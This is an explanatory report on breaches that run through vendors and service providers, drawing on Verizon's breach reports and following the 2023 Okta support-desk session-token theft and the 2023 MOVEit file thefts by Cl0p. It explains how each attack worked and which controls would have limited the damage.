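# Breaches through vendors and service providers: how they get past an organization's own controls, and which restrictions limit the damage

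## How a vendor becomes a way into an organization

Suppose a company pays an outside firm to run its payroll. Every month it sends the firm its employees' names, home addresses, salaries and bank account numbers. A criminal group breaks into the payroll firm's file server and copies everything on it. Nobody breaks into the company's own systems, so its alarms don't go off. Its security staff learn of the theft when the payroll firm calls, or when the group posts a sample of the data and demands money.

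A vendor is any outside company that holds an organization's data, has access to its systems, supplies software it runs, or hosts its machines. In a breach through a vendor, attackers reach the organization's data, accounts or machines through that company or its product. An AI developer may have dozens of vendors, such as cloud providers that run its models, contractors who label its data, and suppliers of ordinary office software.

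Most organizations defend themselves with some mix of login checks, patching (installing fixes for known flaws) and monitoring. These protect the organization's own accounts, software, network and computers, but not those of a vendor such as a payroll firm. Attackers sometimes go on from the vendor into the organization's systems. When they do, they tend to use a login that the organization issued or a program that it chose to install, so the checks let them through.

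An organization's exposure to a vendor is everything an attacker could take or reach with full control of that vendor. In the payroll case, that includes the records of people who left the company years ago, if the firm never deleted them.

### Keys, tokens and accounts

A credential is anything that proves identity to a system. The most familiar kind is a password, often backed by a second proof such as a code on a phone (multifactor authentication, or MFA). Much of the traffic between an organization and its vendors uses less familiar credentials.

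A session token is a short piece of data that a website gives a user's browser after they enter a password and a code, so that they don't have to log in again on every page. The browser sends the token with each request as evidence that the user has already logged in. Anyone with a copy can act as that user, without the password or code, until the token expires. In 2023, attackers broke into the support desk of Okta, a company that runs logins for other businesses, and used session tokens to enter some of its customers' accounts.

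Programs have their own kind of credential, the API key, which is a secret string that one program sends to another service with each request. Usually no person logs in, so there is nobody to ask for a verification code. Customers of AI companies use these keys to call the models, and the AI company bills whoever owns the key. Developers also leave keys in shared code. In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025), an annual study by the US telecommunications company, owners took a median of 94 days to deal with a secret that had leaked into a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub.

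An OAuth grant gives one service permission to act inside another. For example, if a sales team wants its chat tool to look up customer records, an administrator clicks "allow" and the records system issues a token to the chat tool. The tool can then read those records at any time without the administrator being present. The chat tool's maker holds the token, which often keeps working even after the administrator's password is changed.

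A service account is an account used by software rather than a person, for example to copy files to a backup every night. Nobody is there to receive a login code by phone. The password may go unchanged for years, because changing it could break whatever depends on it.

The scope of a credential is the set of data and actions it permits. Rotation means replacing a credential and invalidating the old one, though it is easy to forget to invalidate the old one. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), a leaked master key for LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to many AI models, still worked because nobody had revoked it. Attackers used it to steal GitHub tokens and then published a malicious software package, which stole more credentials and installed a backdoor.

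### Four routes

In the simplest route, shown by the payroll example, **the vendor holds a copy of the data** and the attackers steal that copy. In 2024, a ransomware group stole millions of personal records this way from Change Healthcare, which handles claims and payments for American medical providers. The customer's login checks, patching and monitoring don't help, because the attackers never touch anything the customer runs. The customer can only choose what to send and how long the vendor may keep it. Verizon's analysts recommend closely examining the security of such a vendor's own environment. That is reasonable, but the vendor still has to defend the data.

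A customer can do more to protect its data when the data sits in an account that its own staff log in to, because its login rules still matter. In 2024 an attacker used stolen passwords to enter customers' accounts at Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other companies. The attacker did not break into Snowflake itself in the usual sense. The accounts lacked MFA, which Snowflake did not then require.

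In the next route, **the vendor holds credentials that work in the customer's systems**. The standard example is the American retailer Target, which attackers entered in 2013 through a heating and air-conditioning contractor. The attackers pass the login check because the credential is genuine, and patching doesn't stop them if they need no software flaw. Their activity also looks, at least at first glance, like the vendor account's everyday use. But because it takes place in systems or accounts that the customer controls, the customer can still limit the credential's scope, set when it expires, restrict which parts of the network it reaches and log its use. Verizon advises walling off these vendors' network connections, putting an age limit on API keys and requiring MFA, with rules that may need to be stricter than those for employees.

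A vendor that has no access to a customer's systems and holds none of its data can still let attackers in through **software that the customer runs**. The software may have a flaw, as the file-transfer program MOVEit did in 2023, or attackers may break into the supplier and add their own code to the product. When attackers compromised the LiteLLM package, installing it was enough to expose a customer's cloud keys. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* put the number of organizations involved at more than 2,500.

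Login checks don't stop this, because the attackers' code runs with whatever permissions the program already has. Patching cannot fix a flaw that the supplier has not yet discovered, and a poisoned update arrives through the patching process itself, so the most diligent customers may install it first. Patching does help with known flaws, but slowly. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) gives a median of five days before someone on the internet starts scanning for a flaw that the US government lists as exploited. Two editions later, the report gives a median of 43 days for organizations to fix such flaws completely. The controls that still work limit what the program can reach: keeping it off the open internet, separating it from other systems, and not leaving cloud keys where it can read them.

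In other cases, **the vendor hosts the customer's machines**. On October 30, 2026, the cloud host Northflank told its customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports that customers were told to assume attackers had decrypted all their environment variables, the settings a host passes to a program when it starts, where developers usually put API keys. An attacker who controls the layer beneath a customer's application can bypass its patches and login protections, however thorough, and any monitoring that runs on the same machines.

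Northflank seems to have responded quickly. It received an alert at 11:43, had an engineer working on it a minute later and made a first network fix at 12:02. Its customers still had to treat their secrets as compromised. They could act only outside the host, by revoking keys at the companies that had issued them and checking those companies' usage and billing logs for activity that was not theirs. Before the incident, they could also have stored fewer keys there and used keys with fewer permissions.

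Real cases often combine these. In 2025 attackers obtained OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chat application from the company Salesloft, and used them to take customer data that Drift's users kept in Salesforce. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) describes this as two vendor relationships failing together, because one vendor lost the credential and another held the data. The victims had contracts with both vendors, but often the company that attackers break into is a vendor's own vendor, with which the organization has no agreement.

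### What the attackers want

Attackers mostly want money. In the 2026 edition of its report, Verizon attributes most outside attacks to organized criminal groups and close to 15% to groups with ties to a state.

Extortion is the best-known way to make money from a breach. The attackers encrypt a victim's files, or copy them and threaten to publish them, and demand payment. But 69% of ransomware victims in Verizon's 2026 data did not pay, and the median payment was $139,875. Attacking a vendor gives extortionists some extra leverage because the vendor's customers suffer too. The attack on Change Healthcare, in which records were also stolen, caused substantial downtime at companies that used its services.

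Other groups sell the personal data or access they steal. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) describes a group called TeamPCP that poisoned several developer tools, including LiteLLM. The group harvested cloud keys and GitHub tokens from the systems that build software with those tools, and later sold the access to ransomware crews. An organization whose keys are stolen may therefore not learn of the theft until a different group attacks it.

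In LLMjacking, a newer kind of attack, a thief steals access to paid AI models, usually an API key, and uses or resells it while the owner gets the bill. Northflank's customers reported this kind of misuse on the day of the warning. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) lists Northflank among several recently breached companies and reports that hackers had been harvesting AI access tokens for LLMjacking. Attackers have reason to look for these keys on any machine they reach, because they can profit from a stolen key within minutes, without negotiating a ransom.

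All three yield more when the target has many customers, because the attacker does most of the work of finding a way in, learning the system's layout and writing tools to extract data only once. The Snowflake attacker noticed that multiple accounts on the platform had the same weakness, passwords without MFA, and built tools to find those accounts, enter them and copy their data. Verizon reports around 165 victim organizations. Credentials for about 80% of the accounts involved had already leaked.

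An attacker who can reuse the same tools against 165 victims can tolerate most of them refusing to pay. For example, if 31% of them paid $139,875 each, the attacker would collect about $7 million after preparing only once. This figure is only an illustration, because the payment rate and amount come from ransomware cases in a later year and nobody has shown that Snowflake's customers paid anything like this. The conclusion would hold even if the figure were much too high.

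### How common it is

Estimates of how often breaches involve third parties usually come from Verizon's annual report, which pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including incident responders, police forces and insurers. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorized person definitely obtained data. The share of breaches with "third-party involvement" has risen steeply.

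| Edition | Period covered | Confirmed breaches | Third-party share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | November 2022 to October 2023 | 10,626 | 15% |
| 2025 | November 2023 to October 2024 | 12,195 | 30% |
| 2026 | November 2024 to October 2025 | more than 22,000 | 48% |

Because of how it is defined, the last figure doesn't measure the share of breaches that an organization could avoid by controlling its vendors more tightly.

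Verizon introduced the measure in the 2024 edition and chose a broad definition of "third party". The measure counts breaches in which a business partner was the point of entry, break-ins at a partner's premises, thefts from outside companies that process or store data, and hijacked software updates. It also counts the exploitation of flaws in purchased software, which the analysts called "the controversial part". They left out exploited misconfigurations because customers can cause those on their own.

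The measure controversially includes software vulnerabilities because customers choose their suppliers. It is meant to capture breaches that an organization might have avoided by picking vendors with better security records. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports that Alex Pinto, who leads the research, gave the same reason in a webinar on the 2025 edition, saying that the choice of vendor influences whether an organization is vulnerable. That edition acknowledges that not every definition would include software vulnerabilities.

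Verizon's 2026 report uses tidier wording, describing three kinds of relationship: a vendor in the software supply chain, a vendor hosting the organization's data, and a vendor with a connection to its environment. These match the four routes above fairly well, with data storage and hosting sharing a category. The definition seems to have stayed much the same across the editions, since the 2026 report presents the list as a reminder of what the measure covers, and the 2025 report already organized its advice under the same three headings.

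Verizon changed how it collected data for 2026. It added contributors and put much more effort into collecting in bulk from major public extortion and espionage campaigns, and the number of breaches in its data nearly doubled. Campaigns that hit hundreds of organizations at once are especially likely to run through a shared vendor or product. Some of the rise from 30% to 48% may therefore come from better coverage of these cases, but the report doesn't provide enough information to tell how much.

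Verizon doesn't publish how much of the 48% consists of flawed software, but its other figures allow a guess. Attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 31% of the roughly 20,000 breaches that involved no insider mistake or misuse, or about 6,200 breaches. Verizon counts the majority of these as third-party breaches, which could mean anything from just over half to all of them. Software flaws would therefore account for between 3,100 and 6,200 of the roughly 10,600 third-party breaches, or 30% to 60%. In a typical case of this kind, the supplier had no login to the customer's systems and held none of its data, so restricting the supplier's access would have made no difference.

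The count also includes breaches that need other remedies. For the Snowflake breaches, the remedy was MFA on the customers' own accounts. When a vendor loses its copy of the data, tight limits on its credentials don't help either, but sending it less data would have.

The figure also misses some incidents and ignores the size of those it counts. Verizon's analysts noted in 2025 that when a vendor's failure stops its customers from working, the event often appears as an insurance claim and never as a reported incident. Using a stolen key to run up an AI bill may not count as a breach if the thief reads no one's data. Because the figure counts the loss of one mailing list the same as the loss of a million medical records, it would not show the benefit of a restriction that made breaches smaller but not fewer.

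In the 2026 edition, Verizon's analysts attributed "a good number" of the cloud-based third-party incidents that made the news in 2025 to missing MFA, credentials that nobody had rotated properly, or accounts with more permissions than they needed. They do not say how many. Restrictions could plausibly have caught these failures.

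## The 2023 Okta breach: customers' accounts entered through a support desk

Okta sells login services to other companies. A customer's employees sign in once, on an Okta page, and can then open the company's email, chat and other tools without separate passwords. Administrators at the customer decide who can open what, so someone who takes over an administrator's account can add users or change how the whole company logs in. In the autumn of 2023, an attacker got in through Okta's help desk and took over administrators' sessions at several customers, without breaking into the login service itself.

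### How the attacker got into the support system

Okta's support staff worked on customers' problems in a case management system that another company hosted, according to BTW Media, which cites Okta's annual report. For Okta's customers, that host was a vendor's vendor. The system had a service account that could view and update support cases.

*Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) traced the break-in to this service account. Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, reported that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and that the service account's username and password had been saved in the employee's personal Google account. Anyone who broke into that Google account, or into a personal device that used it, could read the password. Bradbury calls this the most likely route, but Okta did not prove it.

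The username and password were enough to log in because the account had no MFA. Service accounts generally can't use MFA, and Dan Goodin of Ars Technica took this to be the reason, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2023). But he did not accept it as an excuse, writing that Okta could still have limited the network addresses from which the account could log in or changed its credentials regularly.

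The attacker had access from September 28 to October 17, 2023, and opened files belonging to 134 of Okta's more than 18,000 customers, or fewer than 1%.

### Why a support file worked as a login

When a web page misbehaves, a support agent often asks for a HAR (HTTP Archive) file, a recording of what the customer's browser exchanges with a website. According to Johnson's *Introducing HAR Sanitizer*, the file contains every request and response, with its headers, cookies, data and timing. An engineer can use the recording to see what went wrong without recreating the customer's computer and network.

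One of the cookies holds the session token. Okta checks the password and second factor at login, then mostly accepts the token in their place. A full recording of a logged-in session therefore contains what an attacker needs to continue the session from another browser.

This is why a stronger login didn't help much. At BeyondTrust, a security company, the administrator logged in with FIDO2, a standard that resists phishing by requiring proof from a physical key or a trusted device. But the token that Okta issued afterwards worked without that proof. Staff at the password manager company 1Password confirmed the same weakness by experiment. One team made a new HAR file, and another used Burp Suite, a tool for altering web traffic, to load the file's cookies into a browser, which let them repeat what the intruder had done.

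A stolen token has limits even before it expires, because someone can end the session and Okta requires users to prove their identity again before it opens certain pages.

### What happened at 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare

Bradbury counts five customers whose sessions the attacker hijacked. Three of them published accounts.

An IT employee at 1Password had made a HAR file at Okta's request and uploaded it. Early on September 29, the attacker used the session recorded in it. According to 1Password's *Security Incident report* (2023), the attacker first tried to open the employee's dashboard, but Okta blocked the attempt. The attacker then changed and activated a connection that let people log in to 1Password's Okta through Google, which could have provided a way back in after the stolen session ended. Next, the attacker requested a list of administrators, which triggered an automatic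 email to the employee. The employee had not requested the list and alerted the security team. On October 2, the attacker returned and tried the Google connection, but 1Password had already removed it.

The same day, an Okta support agent asked a BeyondTrust administrator for a HAR file. Within 30 minutes of the upload, someone was using the administrator's session from an IP address in Malaysia, which suggests that the attacker was watching for new files. BeyondTrust had set Okta to open the administrators' console only on company-managed devices (BeyondTrust, 2023). This setting, which was not Okta's default, kept the attacker out of the console. Okta's main dashboard required MFA again, which blocked the attacker there too.

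But the token also worked on Okta's API, where the device rule didn't apply. The attacker used the API to create an account called "svc_network_backup", a name similar to those of BeyondTrust's real service accounts. BeyondTrust's monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff disabled the new account before the attacker could use it.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic for other companies, was the last of the three to be attacked. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) report in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that on October 18 the attacker used a token from a support ticket to enter Cloudflare's Okta system with administrator rights, and compromised two employees' accounts in it. Cloudflare's staff contained the attack before it reached customer data or the production network. Cloudflare's report is less specific than the other two and doesn't identify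 the alert that revealed the attacker.

| Control | Company | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Console opens only on managed devices | BeyondTrust | Blocked the console, but not the API |
| Okta's check before opening a user's dashboard | 1Password, BeyondTrust | Blocked the dashboard |
| Removal of the altered Google connection | 1Password | Blocked the return visit, after an alarm |
| Separate protection for production systems | Cloudflare | Helped keep the attacker out of them |
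| Automatic email about the administrator list | 1Password | Raised an alarm only |
| Monitoring of administrators' activity | BeyondTrust, Cloudflare | Raised an alarm only |
| FIDO2 at login | BeyondTrust | Neither blocked the stolen session nor raised an alarm |

The blocks already in place took away some of the attacker's options, but the attacks ended only when people who had seen an alarm stepped in. BeyondTrust had a good device rule, yet the attacker still created an account. Johnson also credits Cloudflare's hardware keys, which may have prevented further logins elsewhere but can't have stopped the replay of a token that Okta had already issued.

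1Password was arguably lucky that the intruder requested the list, because without the resulting email the Google connection might have stayed active for longer. The company's staff thought the intruder was trying to stay unnoticed and gather information for a more sophisticated attack. 1Password has since added alerts, shortened administrators' sessions and reduced the number of people with the highest level of access.

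### Eighteen days from the first warning

1Password contacted Okta on September 29, the day of the attack. Okta's investigators suspected that 1Password had fallen for phishing or had malware on one of its machines. 1Password thought the most likely cause was malware on the employee's laptop, although a scan had found none.

Okta's logs misled both companies. Opening a file from within a support case recorded one type of event, but the attacker used a separate Files tab, which recorded a different type with a different record ID. Okta's investigators searched the events linked to the cases, so 1Password was told that the support engineer had not opened its file until after the attack, and 1Password saw no sign of anyone else opening it. Bradbury acknowledges that Okta missed the suspicious downloads for 14 days while actively investigating.

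BeyondTrust was more insistent. It raised its concerns on October 2, ruled out its own systems as the source, and asked the next day for the case to go to Okta's security team. It repeated its argument in calls on October 11 and 13. A third customer reported suspicious activity on October 12. Okta's staff finally found the file downloads by searching for an IP address the attacker had used, which BeyondTrust supplied on October 13. They identified the service account on October 16 and disabled it the next day, 18 days after 1Password's first report.

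At least one customer, BeyondTrust, would have escaped if Okta had found the compromised service account over the weekend before October 2. The attacker used that account to take a HAR file that BeyondTrust's administrator didn't create until October 2.

Stolen tokens could still work after Okta disabled the account. On October 17 Okta also revoked the tokens in the files it knew the attacker had opened, but its log was missing the attacker's final hours. It noticed the gap on October 18, and on October 19 it found more downloads, revoked the tokens in those files and identified Cloudflare as the fifth target. Cloudflare's token was probably among those revoked on October 19, which would explain how the attacker entered Cloudflare's account a day after losing access to the support system.

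Cloudflare noticed the attack more than 24 hours before Okta notified it, and contacted Okta first. Only one of the five customers seems to have learned of the hijacking from Okta, as the other four had raised the matter themselves.

### The list of support users

On the first day, September 28, the attacker also took a report containing customers' contact details. Okta did not disclose this until November 29. Duo reports that Okta's staff rechecked their analysis and recreated the reports that the attacker had run in the support system. According to BTW Media, the September 28 report came out smaller than the file in the download log when staff used the filters they had first assumed, while the unfiltered version was much larger and a better match.

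The attacker had therefore downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used that support system. The attacker did not enter the separate support systems used by some US government customers and users of Okta's Auth0 product. According to figures from Bradbury in The Record, a name and an email address were the only contact information in the downloaded report for 99.6% of the people listed.

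Axios' *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023) presented this as a correction to the original figure, but the two figures measure different things. The 1% refers to customers whose files the attacker opened, and Okta did not raise its count of hijacked customers. A name on the contact list is much less harmful than a live token, but attackers can still use it. Many support users were Okta administrators, and about 6% of Okta's customers, more than 1,000 companies, let administrators log in without MFA. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) noted in its first story on the breach that, weeks earlier, attackers had talked employees at two casino companies into resetting MFA for Okta administrators. A list of administrators would help with such deception. Okta said in November that it had no direct evidence of anyone using the list.

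### Who did it

Okta has not publicly named the attacker. Charlotte Wylie, its deputy chief information security officer, told KrebsOnSecurity that the attacker was a "known threat actor" that had targeted Okta and its customers before. BTW Media says in a later review of the case that no authoritative public attribution exists.

Calling the attacker a criminal group is therefore an inference, based mainly on resemblance to other attacks. After comparing notes with Okta support, 1Password's staff saw similarities to a known campaign in which attackers take over top-level administrators' accounts and add a second login provider. The casino attackers had also targeted Okta administrators. A second intrusion at Cloudflare, in November 2023, is some evidence against the inference. The intruder used credentials that Cloudflare had failed to replace after the Okta breach, and Prince, Graham-Cumming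 and Bourzikas attribute that intrusion to a state in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*. But the November intruder may have obtained the credentials from whoever stole them in October, so the October attacker could still have been a criminal group.

### Which of the fixes would have worked

Bradbury's report lists four fixes. The first, disabling the service account, ended this attacker's access to the support system but would not prevent another such theft. Okta also stopped employees from signing in to Chrome with personal Google profiles on work laptops. That would have stopped the breach at its first step, when the password left Okta's control, although an employee can still copy a password somewhere else. New monitoring of the support system could have shortened the 18 days if it covered the Files tab. The four fixes do not include Goodin's first suggestion, limiting the addresses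 from which a support service account can log in.

The fourth fix deals with the stolen token. Okta now records which network an administrator logs in from, using the number that identifies an internet provider or other large network (its ASN). If a later request in the same session comes from a different network, Okta ends the session. Winterford writes in *Protecting Administrative Sessions in Okta* that this was optional at first, that more than 9,000 customers adopted it within three months, and that Okta then turned it on by default.

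This check would probably have stopped the attacks on 1Password and BeyondTrust at the first request. The attacker reached 1Password's Okta through a rented server in the United States and BeyondTrust's through the Malaysian address. Most of the addresses Bradbury published in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* were commercial VPN nodes, which an administrator is unlikely to use. The check also applies to API requests, so it closes the gap in BeyondTrust's device rule. An attacker who uses a machine on the administrator's own network can still pass it. Customers can choose a stricter version that ties the session to a single IP address, but it also logs out administrators who change networks. A sender-constrained token would give stronger protection, because a copy doesn't work without the owner's cryptographic key.

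Okta's other changes would have helped less evenly:

- **Shorter sessions.** Since January 2024 an administrator's session has by default ended after 12 hours, or after 15 minutes without activity. The 12-hour limit would not have helped BeyondTrust, where the attacker arrived within half an hour. The 15-minute limit might have, but only if the administrator had stopped working and the attacker had been slow.
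- **A new login check before critical changes.** Okta began offering this in February 2024. It covers enabling an outside login provider, which is close to what the attacker did at 1Password with nothing but a stolen session. It's less clear that it would have helped BeyondTrust, because Winterford describes it as a feature of the console and the attacker used the API.
- **Address limits on API tokens.** In its closing statement on the breach, Okta recommends restricting these long-lived tokens to listed addresses. That is useful in general, but the attacker called BeyondTrust's API with a session cookie.
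- **A new retention policy for the support system.** Okta mentions this in the same statement without giving a period. Earlier deletion could have reduced the number of customers whose files the attacker found. It would not have saved BeyondTrust's file, which was less than 30 minutes old.

Removing the session tokens from files before upload would have prevented the attacker from using them to enter customers' accounts. The attacker could still have read the 134 customers' files and taken the contact list. This safeguard would have worked even though the attacker had Okta's password and Okta's investigators were looking at the wrong logs.

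Okta already recommended removing credentials from HAR files before sharing them, and Bradbury repeated that advice in his first public notice about the breach. But Okta's agents were requesting the files, and its portal accepted them with live tokens inside. Following the advice required a busy administrator to know, in the middle of a support case, which parts of a long technical file to delete.

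Software now does much of this redaction. Cloudflare's free tool runs in the user's browser and removes session cookies and tokens from HAR files, so Cloudflare never receives them. If an engineer needs to read a token to diagnose a fault, the tool can in some cases remove only its cryptographic signature, which leaves the contents readable but the token useless for logging in. Okta's support portal similarly cleans HAR files on the customer's computer before uploading them. Okta's cleaning doesn't work on zipped files, and Auth0's *How to Manually Redact Sensitive Information* warns that it can miss a password field with an unusual name.

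Since the autumn of 2024, Chrome and Edge have left cookies and authorization headers out of HAR files by default. Users must turn on a setting to include them, as Chromium's *[network] Export sanitized HARs by default* explains. Some support desks ask customers to include them. *What is a HAR file?* by Posit, a maker of data-science software, tells customers that the company's engineers need the headers in most cases and explains how to include them. WPO365's *Create a HAR file with sensitive data* makes the same request for some problems.

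A customer can now keep its employees from fulfilling such a request over its own network. Cloudflare's *Detect and sanitize HAR files* (2026) describes a filter that detects HAR files in employees' web traffic and blocks their upload unless Cloudflare's tool has cleaned them. If someone edits a file after cleaning, the filter treats it as unsafe again. The filter works regardless of what the vendor's portal accepts, but a company that applies it strictly may need another way to get help with problems in the login itself.

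## The 2023 MOVEit thefts: data taken from vendors and their vendors

The attacker in the Okta breach searched uploaded files for tokens that opened other systems. In the MOVEit thefts, which began four months earlier, a criminal group called Cl0p wanted the files themselves. It copied them in bulk from servers around the world and threatened to publish them unless the owners paid. Most of the organizations whose data it took did not run MOVEit themselves but had a vendor, or a vendor's vendor, that did.

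### Why sensitive files pile up on a transfer server

The patient records a hospital sends to a laboratory, or the salary data an employer sends to a pension company, are often too large or too sensitive to email. The sender can instead leave the files on a file-transfer server, where the recipient collects them. With MOVEit Transfer, a product of the American company Progress Software, people can log in and attach files by hand, or two organizations' computers can exchange files on a schedule.

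Once the recipient has the file, the copy on the server has no further use, but deleting it takes effort and nothing stops working if it stays. In *MOVEit File Transfer System Privacy Breach*, Ralph (2025), who served as privacy commissioner of the Canadian province of Nova Scotia, reports that the province's MOVEit system had a default retention period of 14 days. Users decided how long to leave files there, without guidance from the government, and some left them for much longer. The government had worked with the supplier since 2006 but never carried out the privacy assessment that its own policy required from 2008.

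A file-transfer server such as MOVEit collects files that would otherwise sit in separate, less exposed systems, and it is usually reachable from the internet so that outsiders can use it. The internet-scanning company Censys found more than 3,000 MOVEit installations exposed before the flaw became public, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Censys researcher Emily Austin pointed out in TechTarget's *Clop MoveIt Transfer attacks affect over 2,000 organizations* that a single installation could hold data for tens or hundreds of other organizations.

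### How Cl0p took the files

MOVEit's web portal had a SQL injection flaw, which let text sent to a web page reach the database behind it as a command. Cl0p used the flaw to get in without a password and gain administrator privileges. It then installed a small program, named to look like part of MOVEit, and downloaded files. In two thefts examined in Kroll's *MOVEit Vulnerability Investigations Uncover Additional Exfiltration Method* (2023), the attackers began taking data less than 15 minutes after breaking in, and automated copying continued for hours.

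*#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, dates the first thefts to May 27, 2023, the Saturday of an American holiday weekend. Progress published a warning and a patch on May 31. For those four days the attackers were using a zero-day, a flaw the supplier had not yet fixed.

Cl0p had probably known about the MOVEit flaw for almost two years before the 2023 thefts. Kroll, a firm that investigates breaches, searched its clients' old server logs and found matching activity in July 2021 and April 2022. Kroll's *Clop Ransomware Likely Sitting on MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362) Since 2021* (2023) describes commands that made each server return an ID showing which organization it belonged to. Someone seems to have entered them by hand in 2021, but by April 2022 a program was running them against several organizations within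 seconds. The evidence for early testing is stronger than the evidence that Cl0p did it, which rests on internet addresses that match or resemble those in the group's other campaigns. Kroll thinks Cl0p had the MOVEit attack ready when it attacked another transfer product, GoAnywhere, in early 2023, and chose to run the campaigns one at a time.

Cl0p stole data without encrypting its victims' files. Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* suggests that skipping encryption let the group take data from as many organizations as possible before a patch arrived. Backups, the usual defence against ransomware, were no help against theft. Cl0p had robbed so many organizations that on June 6 it posted a general notice telling MOVEit's users to get in touch by June 14 or be named on its website.

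In the same notice, Cl0p claimed to have deleted everything it took from governments, cities and police. On July 17 it listed the British and Irish communications regulators as victims, which Emsisoft took as proof that the claim was false.

### Counting the victims

The security company Emsisoft kept the best-known tally, using breach notices, company filings and Cl0p's website. The January 2024 figures below come from Cybersecurity Dive, which combined Emsisoft's numbers with data from another tracker, KonBriefing Research. Security Affairs reported the August 2023 figures.

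| Date of count | Known organizations | Known individuals |
|---|---|---|
| August 25, 2023 | about 1,000 | 60.1 million |
| Late September 2023 | 2,095 | 62.1 million |
| January 1, 2024 | more than 2,700 | 93.3 million |
| June 28, 2024 | 2,773 | 95.8 million |

These are estimates. Some people appear more than once, some victims never came forward, and part of the data comes from criminals.

In September 2023, Emsisoft analyst Brett Callow told TechTarget that 2,098 organizations were known to be affected and that Cl0p had reached 1,690 of them (81%) through a third party. By January 2024, Cybersecurity Dive put the share at 84%.

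Much of this comes from one vendor, the National Student Clearinghouse, which reports and verifies educational records for American colleges. It had just disclosed that the thefts affected nearly 900 colleges, which probably explains why the number of organizations doubled in a month while the number of individuals rose by only 3%. If Callow's figure includes all 900, about 790 of the other 1,200 victims also lost data through someone else, so even without the Clearinghouse, two-thirds of victims were indirect.

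### Three organizations that did not control the server

Cybersecurity Dive later counted 1,009 colleges exposed through the National Student Clearinghouse, more than a third of all known victims. They included five of the eight Ivy League universities. Cl0p took records from all of them by breaching only the Clearinghouse's MOVEit server.

**Colorado's Department of Health Care Policy and Financing** lost data through IBM, a contractor that used MOVEit. The files held private health information about people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Emsisoft lists 4 million people for this department. IBM is a well-known vendor with security expertise, but such expertise doesn't reveal a flaw that only the attackers know about. IBM's incident response team was helping Nova Scotia investigate the province's own MOVEit theft that same summer.

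**Colorado State University** did not use MOVEit directly either, but it received notices from six vendors: the Clearinghouse and the pension and insurance companies TIAA, Corebridge Financial, Genworth Financial, Sun Life and The Hartford. A university spokeswoman told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no indication it had more vendors than other institutions.

TIAA was an indirect victim, because Cl0p broke into the MOVEit server of its vendor PBI Research Services, which does research for pension and insurance companies. PBI was therefore a vendor's vendor to the university. Cybersecurity Dive traced the PBI theft to at least 63 organizations, at least nine of which had passed on records belonging to others. The theft exposed more than 60 further organizations through TIAA and more than 200 through Milliman, an actuarial firm. In total, the breach of this one server exposed at least 354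 organizations. Emsisoft describes longer chains, in which a vendor's contractor used a subcontractor that used MOVEit.

An organization with six vendors may gain little from improvements at one of them. If five companies hold an employee's national identity number and one deletes it before the theft, the thieves can still get it from the other four.

### What a downstream victim could have controlled

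A downstream victim could not patch MOVEit, because it did not run the software. Even organizations that ran it usually had no chance to patch before the first thefts. Nova Scotia installed the update on June 1, but Cl0p had already taken its data on May 30 and 31. BORN Ontario, a registry of pregnancies and births, lost its files at about 12:30 p.m. on May 31. Progress sent its warning at about 2 p.m., and the registry's email filter quarantined it. Fast patching still mattered for servers Cl0p had not yet reached. Burton and Wyre (2023), of the security company Rapid7, report that break-ins were continuing on June 1.

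Access rules on the victim's own systems made no difference, as in any theft of a vendor's copy. But the vendor could have prevented the theft by keeping its MOVEit web portal off the open internet. BORN Ontario took this approach afterwards. Its new transfer system needs no web portal, and outsiders can reach its data only through a VPN, a private connection that requires its own login. A customer can ask a vendor to do this but can't do it itself, and it would first have to know that the server exists. Cybersecurity Dive reports that many victims couldn't have known that their data passed through MOVEit.

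The publication concluded that victims could do little to prevent such exposure short of keeping paper records. That is about right for preventing the break-ins, but too pessimistic about how much Cl0p could take. Customers have some influence over what is in a file, how long it stays on a server, and whether the server can read it.

**Deleting files after transfer** has the best evidence behind it. Ralph found that much of the stolen information would not have been available to the thieves if Nova Scotia had enforced a retention schedule. The files were so old that notices of the theft went to outdated addresses and never reached thousands of people. Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, said in June 2023 that, as far as her agency knew, the attackers took only what was on a server when they broke in.

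Deleting old files helps less when each new file repeats their records. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Reported Breach HR23-00282* (2024), Cl0p took 120 files, about six gigabytes, from BORN Ontario. The files were being transferred for purposes such as analysis and quality checks, yet they covered 3.4 million people and care given between January 2010 and May 2023. A rule that removed files after 14 days might have left most of them in place, since a new file can contain 13 years of records.

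The risk also depends on how often files are sent and how long they are kept. Suppose a company sends its vendor a complete customer list once a month, and the vendor deletes it after 14 days. A thief who copies the server on a random day finds the list about half the time. If the vendor deletes it after two days, the chance falls to about 7%. But if the company sends the complete list every week, a vendor that keeps files for 14 days always has a full copy on the server. Sending only the records that have changed would limit the loss more than a stricter deletion rule.

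Exceptions also weaken deletion rules. The Government of Nova Scotia's *MOVEit File Transfer* (2025), the privacy assessment completed after the theft, still allows for departments that ask to keep files longer, and suggests requiring a written schedule for deleting them. The biggest difficulty for a downstream victim is that the vendor controls deletion. A customer can put a time limit in the contract, but it can't see whether anyone has deleted the files, least of all at a company with which it has no contract.

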